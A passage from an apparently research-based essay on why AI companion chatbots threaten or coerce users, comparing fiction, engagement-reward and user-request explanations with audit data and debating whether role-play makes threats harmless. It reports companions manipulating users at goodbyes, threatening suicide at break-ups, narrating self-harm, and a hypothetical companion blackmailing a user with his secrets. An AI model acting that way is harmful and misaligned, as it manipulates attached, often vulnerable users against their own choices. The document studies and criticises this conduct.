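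A companion on a general assistant may have no identifiable author. *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here’s what they said about their partners* (Tait, 2026) includes an interview with a woman in a relationship with a customised version of Claude, which described itself as "possessive, protective, devoted". She said she had not set out to create a companion and that "it just kind of happened". The companion's possessiveness may have come from her customisation, from her many small reactions to its replies, or from how the model portrays a devoted man by default. She may like the possessiveness wherever it came from, and nothing in the interview suggests that the companion threatened her.

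This view is weakest for threats that appear in gentle scenes or after a refusal. Replika narrated shooting a user who had only fallen over. Some Character.AI users role-playing a parent and child found the other character flirting with them. Many Replika reviewers complained that its advances continued after they objected, although an objection is a much clearer request than the choice of a romantic character.

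A defender can reply that the model is following an earlier request instead of the latest one. If the character description includes "extremely jealous" and the user writes "please don't be", the model has two conflicting instructions and may follow the first. That would explain Ani's outburst at Carlos, but not Replika's behavior, because Replika usually had no jealous or violent character to play.

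## Evidence that separates the three explanations

All three explanations fit the case of the woman whose Character.AI companion threatened suicide during a break-up. The character came from a book, another user had written him up as a companion, and the threat came just as she tried to leave. Her case therefore doesn't favour any one explanation. Telling them apart requires situations in which they lead to different predictions.

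### Where the predictions differ

The table states each explanation in its plainest form, as if it were the only cause.

| Situation | Fiction | Engagement | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| The description is gentle | Threats in dramatic scenes | Threats wherever they prolong the chat | Almost no threats |
| The user says goodbye | More threats, as at other dramatic moments | More threats than at any other moment | More threats only from possessive characters |
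| Two products share a pretrained model and a description | Similar rates | Different rates if the rewards differ | Similar rates |
| Training includes less coercive fiction | Rate falls | Little change | Little change |
| The reward changes | Little change | Rate changes | Little change |

Threats made when a user says goodbye only partly separate the explanations, because novelists also write dramatic partings. A more useful test would compare a goodbye with an equally dramatic moment when the user is staying, such as when they mention a rival. The fiction explanation predicts threats at both moments, while the engagement explanation predicts them mainly at the goodbye.

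Chen and Hiniker interviewed a man whose ChatGPT companion put more pressure on him in mid-conversation than when he left, the reverse of what the engagement explanation predicts. When he said he was tired of studying, it asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better. When he left for school, it told him to enjoy his day and report back that night. This is only one man's chat history, and the companion's messages were needy rather than threatening.

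### Characters nobody wrote as menacing

If threats come only from people who ask for them, a gentle character should rarely make them. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *CompanionSafe*. They built 1,300 settings, 100 for each of the 13 harmful behaviours that Zhang and colleagues had listed for Replika. For each setting, GPT-4o invented a user and then a companion to suit that user's background and needs. One model played the user, and each of ten models in turn played the companion, seeing only the companion's description and the conversation. Another model judged whether the companion had shown the harmful behaviour, and its judgments closely matched those of human judges (kappa = 0.95).

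On average, the companions behaved harmfully in 9.8% of one-turn conversations and 28.1% of seven-turn ones, although no author had written them to be cruel. But the model playing the user had instructions to press for the behaviour the researchers were looking for, so the request came from the user's messages rather than the character description. The harmful share also varied with the model playing the user, from 5.1% to 18.7% on a sample of 130 settings.

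The ten companion models differed even more. Averaged over all conversation lengths, GPT-5.6 Luna behaved harmfully in 3.8% of conversations and Qwen3-32B in 43.2%. Both were given the same descriptions and the same simulated user, so most of that elevenfold difference must come from the models themselves. These are general-purpose models, so a model apparently doesn't need special training as a companion to behave harmfully in that role. However, the figures cover everything from misinformation to drug use, so they don't measure how often the models made threats.

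Liao and colleagues conclude that even the safest models remain prone to harms specific to relationships. In the five safest models, the four relational behaviours (disregard, control, manipulation and infidelity) averaged 9.5%, against 6.4% for the other nine behaviours. Nearly all of this gap comes from infidelity, which averaged 18.6%. The other three relational behaviours averaged about 6.5%, so these models were no more prone to control and manipulation than to the nine non-relational behaviours.

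Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2025), in *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, tested 16 platforms with 5,000 questions, using the 100 most popular characters and 100 random ones on each. They got unsafe replies 65.1% of the time, nearly four times the rate for general-purpose models. The platforms' models, filters and characters could all contribute to the difference. *Stereotypically Yours* (2026) notes that the unsafe replies varied with a character's demographics, which suggests that its description has some effect. But a character that gives unsafe answers to risky questions may still never threaten a user in ordinary conversation.

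### The goodbye audit reread

The audit of goodbyes on six apps is weaker evidence for the engagement explanation than it first appears, because some of the manipulative replies may come from characters written as clingy boyfriends. De Freitas and colleagues picked a popular character at random for each conversation on Character.AI and on PolyBuzz and Talkie, the two apps with the highest rates of manipulative replies. On Character.AI, unhealthy attachment is twice as common in the most popular character descriptions as in random ones.

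Possessive character descriptions probably can't account for all of the manipulative replies. Suppose that 18% of the audited Character.AI characters had such descriptions, the same share as among the most popular characters, and that every one of them gave a manipulative reply. The remaining characters would still have to do so about 10% of the time to reach the audit's total of 26.5%. Nobody has published a comparable count for PolyBuzz or Talkie, where the share of possessive characters could be much higher.

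Replika has no character authors, yet 31% of its replies to goodbyes were manipulative. The researchers created a new profile for every conversation and said goodbye after four exchanges, so users had no time to shape the companion. This is the best evidence that requests from users and character authors do not fully explain the manipulation. Replika's owner, Luka, could still have asked for a companion that acts as if it minds when people leave. The 31% also includes replies much milder than coercion.

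The researchers tested Chai and Flourish, the wellness app with no manipulative replies, through an API, a connection that lets one program exchange data directly with another. They did not use an API for the other four apps. Flourish and Chai had the two lowest rates of manipulative replies. A company's API may not use the same instructions or model as its app, so some of the difference between the apps could come from the testing method rather than their business models.

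The audit can't show that manipulation is more common at goodbyes than earlier in a conversation, because the researchers judged only the reply to the farewell. They could have made this comparison by also coding the four earlier replies in each conversation for coercive restraint, which can happen at any point in a scene.

A different audit gives a rough idea of how Replika behaves before users say goodbye. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) had simulated users talk to Replika and labelled 1,674 dialogues. The main failure it reports is that Replika mirrored and reinforced users' harmful behaviour, which is nearly the opposite of intimidating them. If Replika mostly goes along with people until they try to leave, this would favour the engagement explanation. But the two audits used different simulated users and counted different things,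 so the comparison is only suggestive.

### One model, three rewards

None of these audits compares two companion apps known to share a pretrained model. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest substitute, an experiment at Meta. The team trained three versions of one Llama 3 model, changing only the weight given to "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. The weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) stayed the same. Because only about 0.1% of replies receive a "Love" reaction, the team trained a reward model to predict which would.

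| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions from users | Messages saying "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart to close a conversation warmly. The model learned to write warm closings itself, such as "Bye! Sending Love!", and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Changing the reward was thus enough to change how the model handled endings, with no change to its pretraining. A reward for continued conversation might instead teach a model to keep users from leaving, but Han and colleagues did not test one or count threats. They found that safety scores fell in both versions trained on Love reactions.

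Changing the training text can also change behaviour, as the story-training experiments showed, but none of them measured a companion's threats.

*When Chatbots Accommodate* used inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the reward that would best explain observed replies, to study about 47,000 turns of conversation with GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika. It found clear differences in style. GPT-4.1 tended to give distressed users advice, while Replika asked questions and offered warmth. But the researchers say the method cannot recover a company's actual training objective from transcripts. A description of the companion as possessive and a reward for long chats could produce the same words. The researchers also left out role-play unconnected to the user's real identity, which excludes many of the scenes where threats occur.

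### How characters change in long conversations

The length of a conversation is also useful evidence, because a character description comes at the start and its influence tends to fade. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews a common explanation for this, which is that the description makes up a shrinking share of the text the model attends to. It cites an experiment in which models drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds.

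Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, for more than 100 rounds. They cut each conversation off at ten points and asked the same test questions at each. The characters gradually became less recognisable and more like the model with no character. They also refused harmful requests more often. Early on, one model playing Lestat answered a question about how to kill someone painfully, but after 102 rounds it refused. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) reports a similar softening in three models, with sarcastic characters becoming less hostile and cold ones warmer.

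If the character description were the only source of the threats, a mafia boss character should become less threatening as the chat goes on. Threats that start late, from a character who was gentle at first, need another source. The companion who threatened suicide changed in this way. His full description might show whether his author planned the change.

A model's default voice can shift too. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' internal activity on a scale from assistant-like to unlike an assistant. The models had no character to play, and a simulated user held 100 conversations of up to 15 turns with them on each kind of topic. Models stayed near the assistant end when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it when the user worked through emotional problems or asked about AI self-awareness, both common topics with AI companions. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn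 LLM Conversations* (2026) describes an argument that the assistant is itself an "underspecified fictional character", filled in with patterns from the training text. A model that drifts away from it might then settle into another character from the same text. This fits the fiction explanation, but a shift in internal activity doesn't show how often a model makes threats.

The softening that Luz de Araujo and colleagues found may not carry over to companion apps. They tested general assistants, which are polite by default. If a company has fine-tuned its model on dialogue from jealous boyfriend characters, a character that drifts towards that model's default could become more threatening. Their simulated user also sent the same messages whatever the character said, so nobody provoked the character or rewarded it for being dramatic. And the models drifted out of character more slowly in conversations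 about the character, which are closer to role-play, than in conversations about practical tasks.

The models in *CompanionSafe* did not get steadily worse as conversations went on, despite the rise from 9.8% to 28.1%. A longer conversation also gives a companion more chances to do something harmful. Of the seven-turn conversations that went wrong, 16% did so at the first reply, 40% at the second or third, 28% at the fourth or fifth, and 16% at the sixth or seventh. A conversation that was still safe after five replies therefore had about a 3% chance of going wrong at the next one, roughly half the chance at the second or third reply.

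### How the causes combine

The three causes can work in sequence. The model learns threatening lines from fiction, the character description makes some of them more likely, and selection for engagement can keep them in the product.

Suppose that a model playing a gentle character would answer 1% of goodbyes by grabbing the user, because it has learned such scenes from novels. A possessive description raises this to 6%, and a fifth of all chats are with possessive characters. The overall rate is then 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 1%, or 2%. Now suppose that the app generates four candidate replies and always shows a grab if there is one, because a grab gets more answers than a plain goodbye. The rate becomes

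0.2 × (1 − 0.94⁴) + 0.8 × (1 − 0.99⁴) ≈ 7.5%

In this example, ending the selection would remove nearly three quarters of the grabs. Replacing every possessive description with a gentle one would remove nearly half, and a model that had never learned the scene would produce none. These reductions add up to far more than 100%, so the threats can't be divided into percentages due to each cause. Removing one cause would lower the rate by an amount that depends on which of the others are present.

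### An experiment that could separate them

A decisive experiment would vary the training text, the reward and the character description independently. Researchers could start by preparing two versions of a small model's training text. The first would contain romances and thrillers as published. In the second, they would rewrite the scenes in which someone threatens or restrains a lover, so that the quarrel ends differently but the scene stays about the same length.

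They would then fine-tune a model from each version with two different rewards, one for replies that human raters think fit the scene and one for replies that keep the user talking. The second reward should come from records of real conversations, as Chai's did, because with simulated users the researchers would be deciding in advance whether people answer threats.

This produces four models. Each would play the same characters under a gentle description and an otherwise identical possessive one, making eight arms. In every conversation, a scripted user would mention dinner with a colleague halfway through and say goodbye at the end. Coders who did not know which arm a conversation came from would count threats and coercive restraint at both points. In *CompanionSafe*, the choice of simulated user greatly changed the results. A fixed script avoids that problem, and no real person has to receive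 a threat.

The number of conversations depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. To detect a rise from p₁ = 5%, the goodbye audit's rate of coercive restraint, to p₂ = 10%, each arm needs

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

conversations, where p̄ is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The answer is about 435 per arm, or 3,480 in all. With 200 conversations per arm, the number the audit collected from each app, researchers would miss such a rise about half the time.

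The researchers would need to train each of the four models several times, because two training runs on the same text can turn out differently by chance, and 435 chats with one model don't measure that variation. Generating the conversations would take fewer resources than this training.

If rewriting the coercive scenes lowers the rate of threats even for gentle characters under the scene-fitting reward, fiction has an effect of its own. If the reward for continued conversation raises the rate at the goodbye but not after the dinner, the model has learned to use threats to keep people talking. If only the possessive descriptions produce threats, regardless of the training text and reward, the request explanation is right. The causes may also depend on each other. For example, the reward for continued conversation might double the rate in models trained on the original novels but have no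 effect in models trained on the rewritten ones. We would expect this result if the reward can only reinforce lines the model already produces.

An easier test requires no model training or cooperation from a company. Researchers could publish the same gentle character and his possessive version on Character.AI, PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai, and repeat the goodbye audit with 435 conversations for each. If the gentle character grabbed users far more often on one platform than on another, the text his author wrote could not explain the difference, because it would be the same on both.

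## Whether a fictional frame makes a threat harmless

Whatever led a companion to write a threatening line, its defenders can reply that the line was only part of a story. Crime novels are full of threats, and nobody calls the police about them. Set out in steps, the defence is:

1. Words spoken in make-believe lack the force they would have in earnest.
2. Role-play with a companion is make-believe that both sides have entered.
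3. So a companion that writes a threatening line in role-play has not threatened anyone.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true of the line in question. Here are four lines to try them on:

- A crime boss tells a rival, played by the user, that he will burn the rival's house down. The user has set up a gang war and wants one.
- A user says she has to log off, and her AI partner grabs her arm between asterisks and says she isn't going anywhere.
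- A user tells her AI partner that she wants to break up, and he says he will kill himself if she leaves.
- A companion tells a user that if he deletes the app, it will send his sister everything he has said about her.

The philosopher Tom Roberts expressed a similar intuition in the University of Exeter's *"Fictional" chatbots help explain popularity of artificial intelligence*, saying users know that "little is at stake, morally speaking, under the surface". He was explaining why people don't mind switching chatbots off. Even if users can't wrong a chatbot, what it writes could still harm them.

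### What storytelling takes away from words

The best-known argument for the first premise is in the philosopher John Searle's *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse* (1975). It starts from the idea that speaking is doing something, such as asserting, asking or promising, and that each of these speech acts has rules. Someone who asserts that it is raining commits herself to the truth of what she says, and she should believe it and have some evidence for it. A journalist who breaks these rules is mistaken or lying, but a novelist who writes that it is raining in Dublin is neither, because she is only pretending to assert it. Her words keep their ordinary meanings, but the conventions of storytelling suspend the commitments they normally carry.

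Searle wrote mainly about assertions, but the idea extends easily to threats. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) explains that, in the classification Searle published a year later, a threat commits the speaker to a future action. An actor playing a mugger makes no such commitment, so nobody in the audience would call him a liar for never planning to shoot.

However, Searle also held that a text is fiction because its author intends to use the conventions of storytelling, not because of any feature of the text. A vampire character or actions written between asterisks are therefore not enough to make a message fiction. He pointed out that a story can also contain statements its author sincerely means, and he took the opening sentence of *Anna Karenina*, about happy and unhappy families, to be Tolstoy's real opinion.

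A threat made inside a story can also be real. Suppose the organiser of a fantasy game has lent one of the players money. In the game, he has a messenger tell the player's knight that people who forget their debts lose their fingers, and he looks hard at the player as he says it. The player has been threatened, even though every word belongs to the story. Schiller, in *Is that a threat?*, calls a threat covert when the speaker only hints at what he will do. In his example, a man toys with a bottle of vinegar and advises his lunch guest to be careful getting up, in case some ends up in his eye. Schiller thinks threats characteristically aim to change the conditions under which someone makes a decision. The organiser does this by giving the player a reason to repay him.

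So the first premise needs a qualification. Words in make-believe lack their usual force unless someone uses the make-believe to say something in earnest.

### Real feelings and real choices

Another philosopher, Kendall Walton, compared fiction to children's games. When children play doctor, a cup can serve as a stethoscope. Walton called such an object a prop, meaning something that makes certain things true within the game, and thought a novel works the same way.

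*The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), by Voinea, Register and colleagues, applies this to companions. The prop is the text on the screen, and users make believe that a person wrote it. This explains how people can love a companion without being deluded about what it is. One woman, who had customised ChatGPT to act as a boyfriend called Leo, said she didn't believe he was real but that "the effects that he has on my life are real".

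Walton thought a viewer at a horror film feels something like fear without really being afraid, because she doesn't believe she is in danger. Other philosophers think she feels ordinary fear. The claim that a fictional frame makes a threat harmless is compatible with either view, since people pay to be frightened.

Feelings about fiction usually differ from feelings about real events in what people do about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotional Responses to Fiction* gives the example of someone at a performance of *Romeo and Juliet* who may grieve for Mercutio but won't challenge his killer to a duel.

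In role-play, a threat aimed at the user's character can also put pressure on the user, because she can only keep her character in the room by staying in the chat. Unlike a theatregoer watching Mercutio die, a user whose companion threatens suicide can keep him alive in the story by not leaving.

A line in a role-play can therefore pressure a user over a real choice even if nobody meant it seriously. The first premise implies that the speaker isn't committed to anything, but it doesn't settle what the hearer has to decide.

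### Whether the user has joined the game

*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) describes two friends playing Dungeons & Dragons. Roberta plays a Ruthless Queen who snaps at Callum's character, a bard, whenever he speaks out of turn. The two players share an understanding of what belongs in the game. If the bard started talking about the equations of fluid flow, Roberta could drop out of character and discuss the rules with Callum.

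A companion can also reply out of character, but the same model generates that reply in the same way as the rest of the story. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants told her companion that she disliked how he steered every conversation towards sex. She was objecting to the role-play itself, but he answered in character that their relationship had already reached that stage and that sexuality was part of his nature.

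Users also differ in how far they are pretending. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) describes an attitude called imaginative affirmation, in which a user imagines that a chatbot's feelings are real while possibly believing they aren't. Such a user doesn't rely on those feelings when she reasons or makes plans. One man in Chen and Hiniker's study seems to fit this description. He said that he and his companion both knew she was virtual, but that her kind words still moved him deeply. A woman in the same study asked her companion whether he would find her if he came into the real world. He said he would, and she concluded that "he probably really did love me".

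Users find it harder to keep pretending when the companion denies that the role-play is fiction. Another participant's companion told her that she didn't need to believe in his existence, because it was "simply the truth". If he later threatened her, it would be hard to excuse the threat as part of the fiction.

A plot that looks like fiction doesn't prove that the user sees it as fiction. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026) examines the case of a user named Brooks. ChatGPT, in the voice of a character called Lawrence, told him a story that followed familiar science-fiction plots, and Brooks believed it, not knowing that he was role-playing. When he confronted the chatbot, it agreed that much of what they had built "was simulated".

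Character.AI's text box carries a notice that everything its characters say is made up. Voinea and colleagues argue that other design choices undermine such notices and make the fiction "leaky". A companion chat looks like any other text conversation, with no chapter headings or loading screens to mark where the story starts. It is also available at any hour and draws on what the user has said about her life. Voinea and colleagues presume that commercial incentives shaped these choices, though a plain message window is also the simplest way to build a chatbot.

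Even a user who knows she is role-playing hasn't agreed to every turn the story might take. Leo's user had asked for a dominant, possessive boyfriend and had told Leo about her sexual fantasies. He then announced that he had two other lovers, which built on one of those fantasies, so she had at least invited something of the kind. But a user who asks for a sweet, patient boyfriend hasn't invited a threat, even if she willingly plays along with the rest.

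### How people stage frightening scenes together

In live role-playing, people act out their characters in person, sometimes for a whole weekend, and a game may include captivity or interrogation. Players use the word "bleed" for feelings that cross over between player and character. Someone who spent the afternoon as a prisoner may still be shaky at dinner, or come to dislike the man who played her guard. Players can experience bleed without mistaking the game for reality, and some seek it out. Organisers commonly prepare for it by describing the content in advance, agreeing on words that soften or stop a scene, and holding a conversation afterwards in which players step out of character.

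Couples who practise dominance play negotiate beforehand what one may do to the other, and usually choose a safeword that ends the scene at once. They often pick an unrelated word such as "red", because "no" and "stop" may be lines in the scene. One partner can then enjoy pleading for mercy and still end the scene with the safeword.

Both practices support part of the defence by showing that a brutal threat can be harmless, or even welcome, without anyone toning down the language. But the players consent only to particular content, and their consent lasts only until someone withdraws it. A partner who carries on after the safeword can't excuse himself by saying the other person agreed to a frightening scene.

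An AI companion is safer than a human partner in some respects. It can't hit anyone, many apps let the user delete or regenerate a reply, and the user can close the app at any time. A defender of this kind of role-play could call these controls a perfect safeword, since they work whether or not the companion cooperates.

But people must also be able to use a safeword without fearing the consequences. If a man told his partner that he would hurt himself if she ever said "red", the word would still end the scene, but she would have a reason to fear saying it. A suicide threat at a break-up likewise attaches a consequence to the user's leaving. The grab is milder because it attaches none, but it also continues the scene after the user has asked to stop.

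A user might want a companion character to try to stop her from leaving. Some couples agree to ignore ordinary protests during a scene but stop when one of them says a chosen word. A companion user could similarly write, "When I say goodnight, try to stop me, unless I type RED." If the character then grabbed her, that would be part of what she had asked for. This arrangement depends on the companion stopping every time she types the word, so it would be safer for the app to detect the word itself than to rely on the model playing the captor.

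### Whether software can threaten anyone

Another defence doesn't depend on the fictional frame. It holds that a threat is something a speaker does on purpose, and that a language model has no purposes. Tiehen argues in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* that models don't understand other minds and therefore can't perform speech acts of any kind. Mallory (2023) holds in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless, although they have meaning within a game of make-believe. If either is right, no AI companion has ever threatened anyone in the strict sense, though its replies can still be threats in the looser, everyday sense.

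The defence that a model can't threaten because it has no intentions undermines the argument from fiction. Searle points out that nobody can pretend to do something without intending to pretend. A model without intentions therefore can't pretend to threaten either, so its words are fiction only if someone else intends them to be.

Searle's treatment of plays suggests that the person who intends a character's threat as fiction might be the character's author. He compares a script to a recipe because it tells the actors how to carry out a pretence. A character description is a recipe in this sense, and someone who wrote a mafia boss certainly meant him as fiction. But when a character whom everyone intended to be gentle threatens the user, no author intended that threat as fiction.

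Walton's theory avoids this difficulty because a prop, such as the cup that stands in for a stethoscope, needs no intentions. But on his view, people take part in a game only if they consider themselves subject to its rules, so the fictional frame doesn't cover a user who has stopped playing or never started.

Mallory's version raises a further problem for the defence. He thinks people can learn about the real world from a chatbot's words, even though those words have meaning only in make-believe. If a user can learn from a chatbot that a museum closes at five, she can also reasonably worry when she reads in its reply that her secrets are about to get out. Williams and Bayne object in *Chatting with Bots* (2024) that the make-believe account does not capture the difference between an advanced chatbot and a calculator.

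A model's inability to mean what it says is also an odd excuse for its threats. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* reports that the researchers Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider certain speech acts, including commitments to future action, inappropriate from systems without bodies or minds. On that view, the inability is a reason for a companion not to produce threats at all.

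### Coercion without a coercer

The philosopher Robert Nozick set out conditions for coercion in 1969 that later writers still argue about. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, by Scott Anderson, restates them one by one. In simplified form, P coerces Q into not doing A if:

- P knowingly threatens to bring about some consequence if Q does A;
- P does this to stop Q, and believes that it will make A less attractive to Q;
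- Q knows about the threat and believes that suffering the consequence would be worse than complying;
- the threat does make A less attractive to Q;
- Q doesn't do A, at least partly to avoid the consequence.

A companion might tell a user that it will write to his sister if he deletes the app. If he believes it and keeps the app for that reason, he meets every condition that Nozick's account of coercion places on Q, the person coerced. The conditions on P, the coercer, concern what P knows, intends and believes, and a language model may not know, intend or believe anything. If it doesn't, the account implies that nobody has coerced the user, although he has given in just as a blackmailed man would.

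Anderson thinks that Nozick explains too little about the coercer. A child with a toy water pistol could satisfy Nozick's conditions on the coercer without being able to coerce anyone. Anderson thinks coercion depends on coercers having power over their victims and using it to get what they want. They look for weak points and raise their demands. Giving in to a robber therefore differs from sheltering from a storm, because the robber may come back for more.

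An AI companion is like a robber in some ways and a storm in others. Like a robber, it can respond to a refusal by pressing harder, and it may have information about what the user is ashamed of. But it usually can't carry out its threats and, like a storm, it may not want anything.

Threatening words can change what someone does even when nobody is coercing them. Suppose the wind carries a sign reading "Trespassers will be shot" from a firing range to the gate of a public footpath, and a walker reads it and goes home. Nobody has threatened her, but she has given up her walk for the same reason that someone who had been threatened would. Calling this coercion would stretch the word. Now suppose the landowner finds the sign and leaves it there because he enjoys the quiet. He is using it to keep people away, even though he didn't write it.

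A company that doesn't know its companion threatens people is like the landowner before he finds the sign. If it learns about the threats and keeps them because they stop users from leaving, it is acting as he did afterwards. Voinea and colleagues argue that people are responsible for harm from their creations that they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented, so a company could be responsible in some cases even if it doesn't benefit. A companion company can monitor conversations and update the model, while a novelist can't watch readers or change a book they already have. The researchers accept that chatbots are fictional characters but still conclude that companies can be to blame for what the characters do to users. *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* (2025) also finds that treating chatbots as fiction doesn't resolve the ethical concerns.

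In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr (2025) doubts that treating a chatbot as someone's proxy can settle who is responsible for its words. He thinks we must either deny that chatbots really speak or broaden our idea of responsibility. For threats, this choice may be less pressing than it seems, because the company can be at fault for failing to stop them, whoever counts as the speaker.

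Philosophers disagree about what "worse" means. Nozick compared a proposal with the normal course of events. Harry Frankfurt objected that a merchant who raises his prices leaves customers worse off than before, yet is only making a poorer offer. Frankfurt instead compared a proposal with how things would be without the speaker's own contribution, which the course handout *Coercion* (2026) calls the subtraction baseline. The two tests give different results for the AI boyfriend who blocked his user until she spent messages winning him back. She normally expected to be able to talk to him, so by Nozick's test blocking her made her worse off. Without the app she would have had no such boyfriend, so by Frankfurt's test the company was only withholding a service. The threat to write to the user's sister is a threat by both tests.

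### The four lines

*On the Immorality of Threatening*, another essay by Anderson, lists background conditions that let a speaker make a credible threat. The table uses these conditions to compare the lines from the user's point of view.

| Condition | Crime boss | Grab at log-off | Suicide at break-up | Exposure of secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Such acts happen, or the speaker could do it | Only in the story | Only in the story | People do it, software can't | Possible if the software can send messages |
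| The speaker resembles people who have done it | Only in the story | In words only | In words and timing | Yes, it has the secrets |
| The hearer can't cheaply escape or prevent it | The user can rewrite the scene | She can close the app | Leaving is what triggers it | He can't take the secrets back |
| Complying seems to prevent it | If the plot says so | The line sets no condition | Yes, while she stays | Yes, until the next demand |
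| People don't make such threats lightly | They do in gangster stories | They do in romances | They seldom do in life | They seldom do in life |

The crime boss has threatened only the rival. The user wanted a gang war, the house is fictional, and she only has to decide what the rival does next. Both premises of the defence hold, so the fictional frame makes this threat harmless, even though it is the most violent of the four lines. The defence would start to fail if the boss named the street where the user really lives.

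The grab isn't a credible threat, because the user can close the app and nothing will follow. It is still a problem, because she spoke as herself and got an answer addressed to her character. How serious it is depends on what she has agreed to and what happens next. If she and her partner end every evening this way, or if he lets go as soon as she repeats herself, it is closer to teasing. If he keeps holding on after she has said plainly that she is leaving, he is ignoring a withdrawal of consent, and the fictional frame no longer excuses him because she has stopped playing.

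A suicide threat from an AI companion can be harmless when the break-up is a scene the user wanted to write. In the test case, the user is actually ending the relationship. She probably knows that the software can't kill itself, but for months she has pretended that the character has feelings. The fictional frame doesn't excuse the threat, because the pretence is why the threat affects her. The threat makes her feel guilty about a decision over her own life just as she tries to stop pretending, and within the story she can avoid the guilt only by staying.

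The defence is weakest for the threat to expose secrets. Searle tests what an author is committed to by asking what would count as a mistake. The Sherlock Holmes stories are set in the real London, so Conan Doyle would have made a mistake if he had sent Holmes by an impossible route. The sister and the secrets are also real, so the user can ask whether the app is able to contact her and there is a true answer, whereas no such question arises about the crime boss's fictional matches.

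If the companion can't contact anyone, its threat is empty, but making an empty threat can still be wrong. Anderson finds that bluffing differs from giving a false warning about someone else roughly as robbery differs from fraud. Credibly threatening to attack someone is more serious than falsely telling him that a stranger will, even if the person making the threat never means to act. Bluffers rely on the record of people who carried out similar threats. A companion's bluff is credible because human blackmailers have followed through, and because the user knows that a company stores his chats.

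### Where people can still disagree

Some will say that an adult who understands the software may ask for any companion she likes, including one that threatens suicide whenever she tries to leave. Others will answer that she can't judge in advance how those threats will feel after a year of attachment. People who practise dominance play have a similar disagreement about scenes without a safeword. Those who accept such scenes still rely on a partner who knows the other person well and will stop if something goes wrong, which an AI companion probably can't do.

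People can also disagree about whether a user has grounds for complaint if she knows that nobody will die but feels guilty anyway and stays another hour. A companion's messages can get sadder in response to her trying to leave, which a film can't do. This is a reason to doubt the view that she has no more complaint than someone who cries at a film.

Finally, they can disagree about whether a line is a threat if nobody intended one. Those who think threats require a mind will call the exposure line a dangerous malfunction, though they may have to revise that description if later models turn out to have goals of their own. Others will judge the line by what the hearer is asked to do, and already call it a threat. Both sides could agree that the user needs protection from the line, but the first might blame the company for letting its product frighten people by accident, and the second for letting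 it blackmail them.

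## Which users are most exposed, and what harm has been shown

AI companions can't carry out most of their threats, so any harm depends largely on how the user takes them. The same threat from a jealous vampire character can make one user laugh and close the app but keep another awake feeling guilty. Researchers have hardly studied how threats affect the people who receive them, though they know a fair amount about who becomes attached to a companion and something about how companion use affects people over weeks or months.

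### Feeling responsible for a chatbot

Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022), in *Too human and not human enough*, searched the r/Replika forum for posts containing words such as "lonely", "therapist" and "panic attack". They discarded posts unrelated to mental health, leaving 582 posts by 500 users, written between June 2017 and April 2021. Negative or potentially harmful experiences appeared in 218 posts and positive ones in 144, with some posts describing both. These counts can't show how common harm is among users, because the search selected people already writing about their mental health.

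The researchers noticed that many users considered Replika's needs and sometimes put them ahead of their own distress, a behavior the researchers call role-taking. People hooked on a phone game don't worry about the game's needs. One user felt guilty about not chatting enough and imagined the Replika sitting by her phone, waiting. Another told Replika about a plan to delete it, and it "began to cry". The user deleted it anyway, then asked the forum how to deal with the guilt. A third felt "extreme guilt" for making their Replika depressed by being negative around it, but couldn't delete it because it was their best friend.

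Some Replikas also talked about hurting themselves. One said it wanted to kill itself, and another narrated cutting its wrist. Even an empty threat of self-harm can pressure someone who has looked after a companion for months, because ignoring it would feel like neglect.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) distinguishes attachment, which leads people to seek comfort when they are distressed, from caregiving, which leads them to comfort someone else. A companion that says it will leave threatens the user's source of comfort, while one that says it will hurt itself appeals to the user's wish to protect it. A user who tries to leave faces both losing that comfort and seeming to desert someone in need.

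De Freitas predicts that pleading will keep people chatting longer if they are more attached to the companion, but this is still untested. In the goodbye experiment, guilt explained none of the extra messages, but the participants had only just met the companion, so the result doesn't show how more attached users would respond.

### Who is easier to intimidate

Strong attachment is the risk factor with the most evidence. In surveys that De Freitas reviews, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. They expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology, but less than losing a pet. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes users who were upset when a companion became less affectionate. One complained to her companion that it no longer sent her gifts, flowers and poems. An explicit threat to leave would probably upset such users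 more.

Companies can also appeal to this attachment. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) quotes a message that Character.AI showed in 2025 to people who were about to delete their accounts, warning that they would lose "the love that we shared". Earlier studies reviewed in the paper found more problematic chatbot use among people with low self-esteem and people who worry a lot about abandonment. Those studies measured how people used chatbots, so they don't show whether the same people are easier to frighten.

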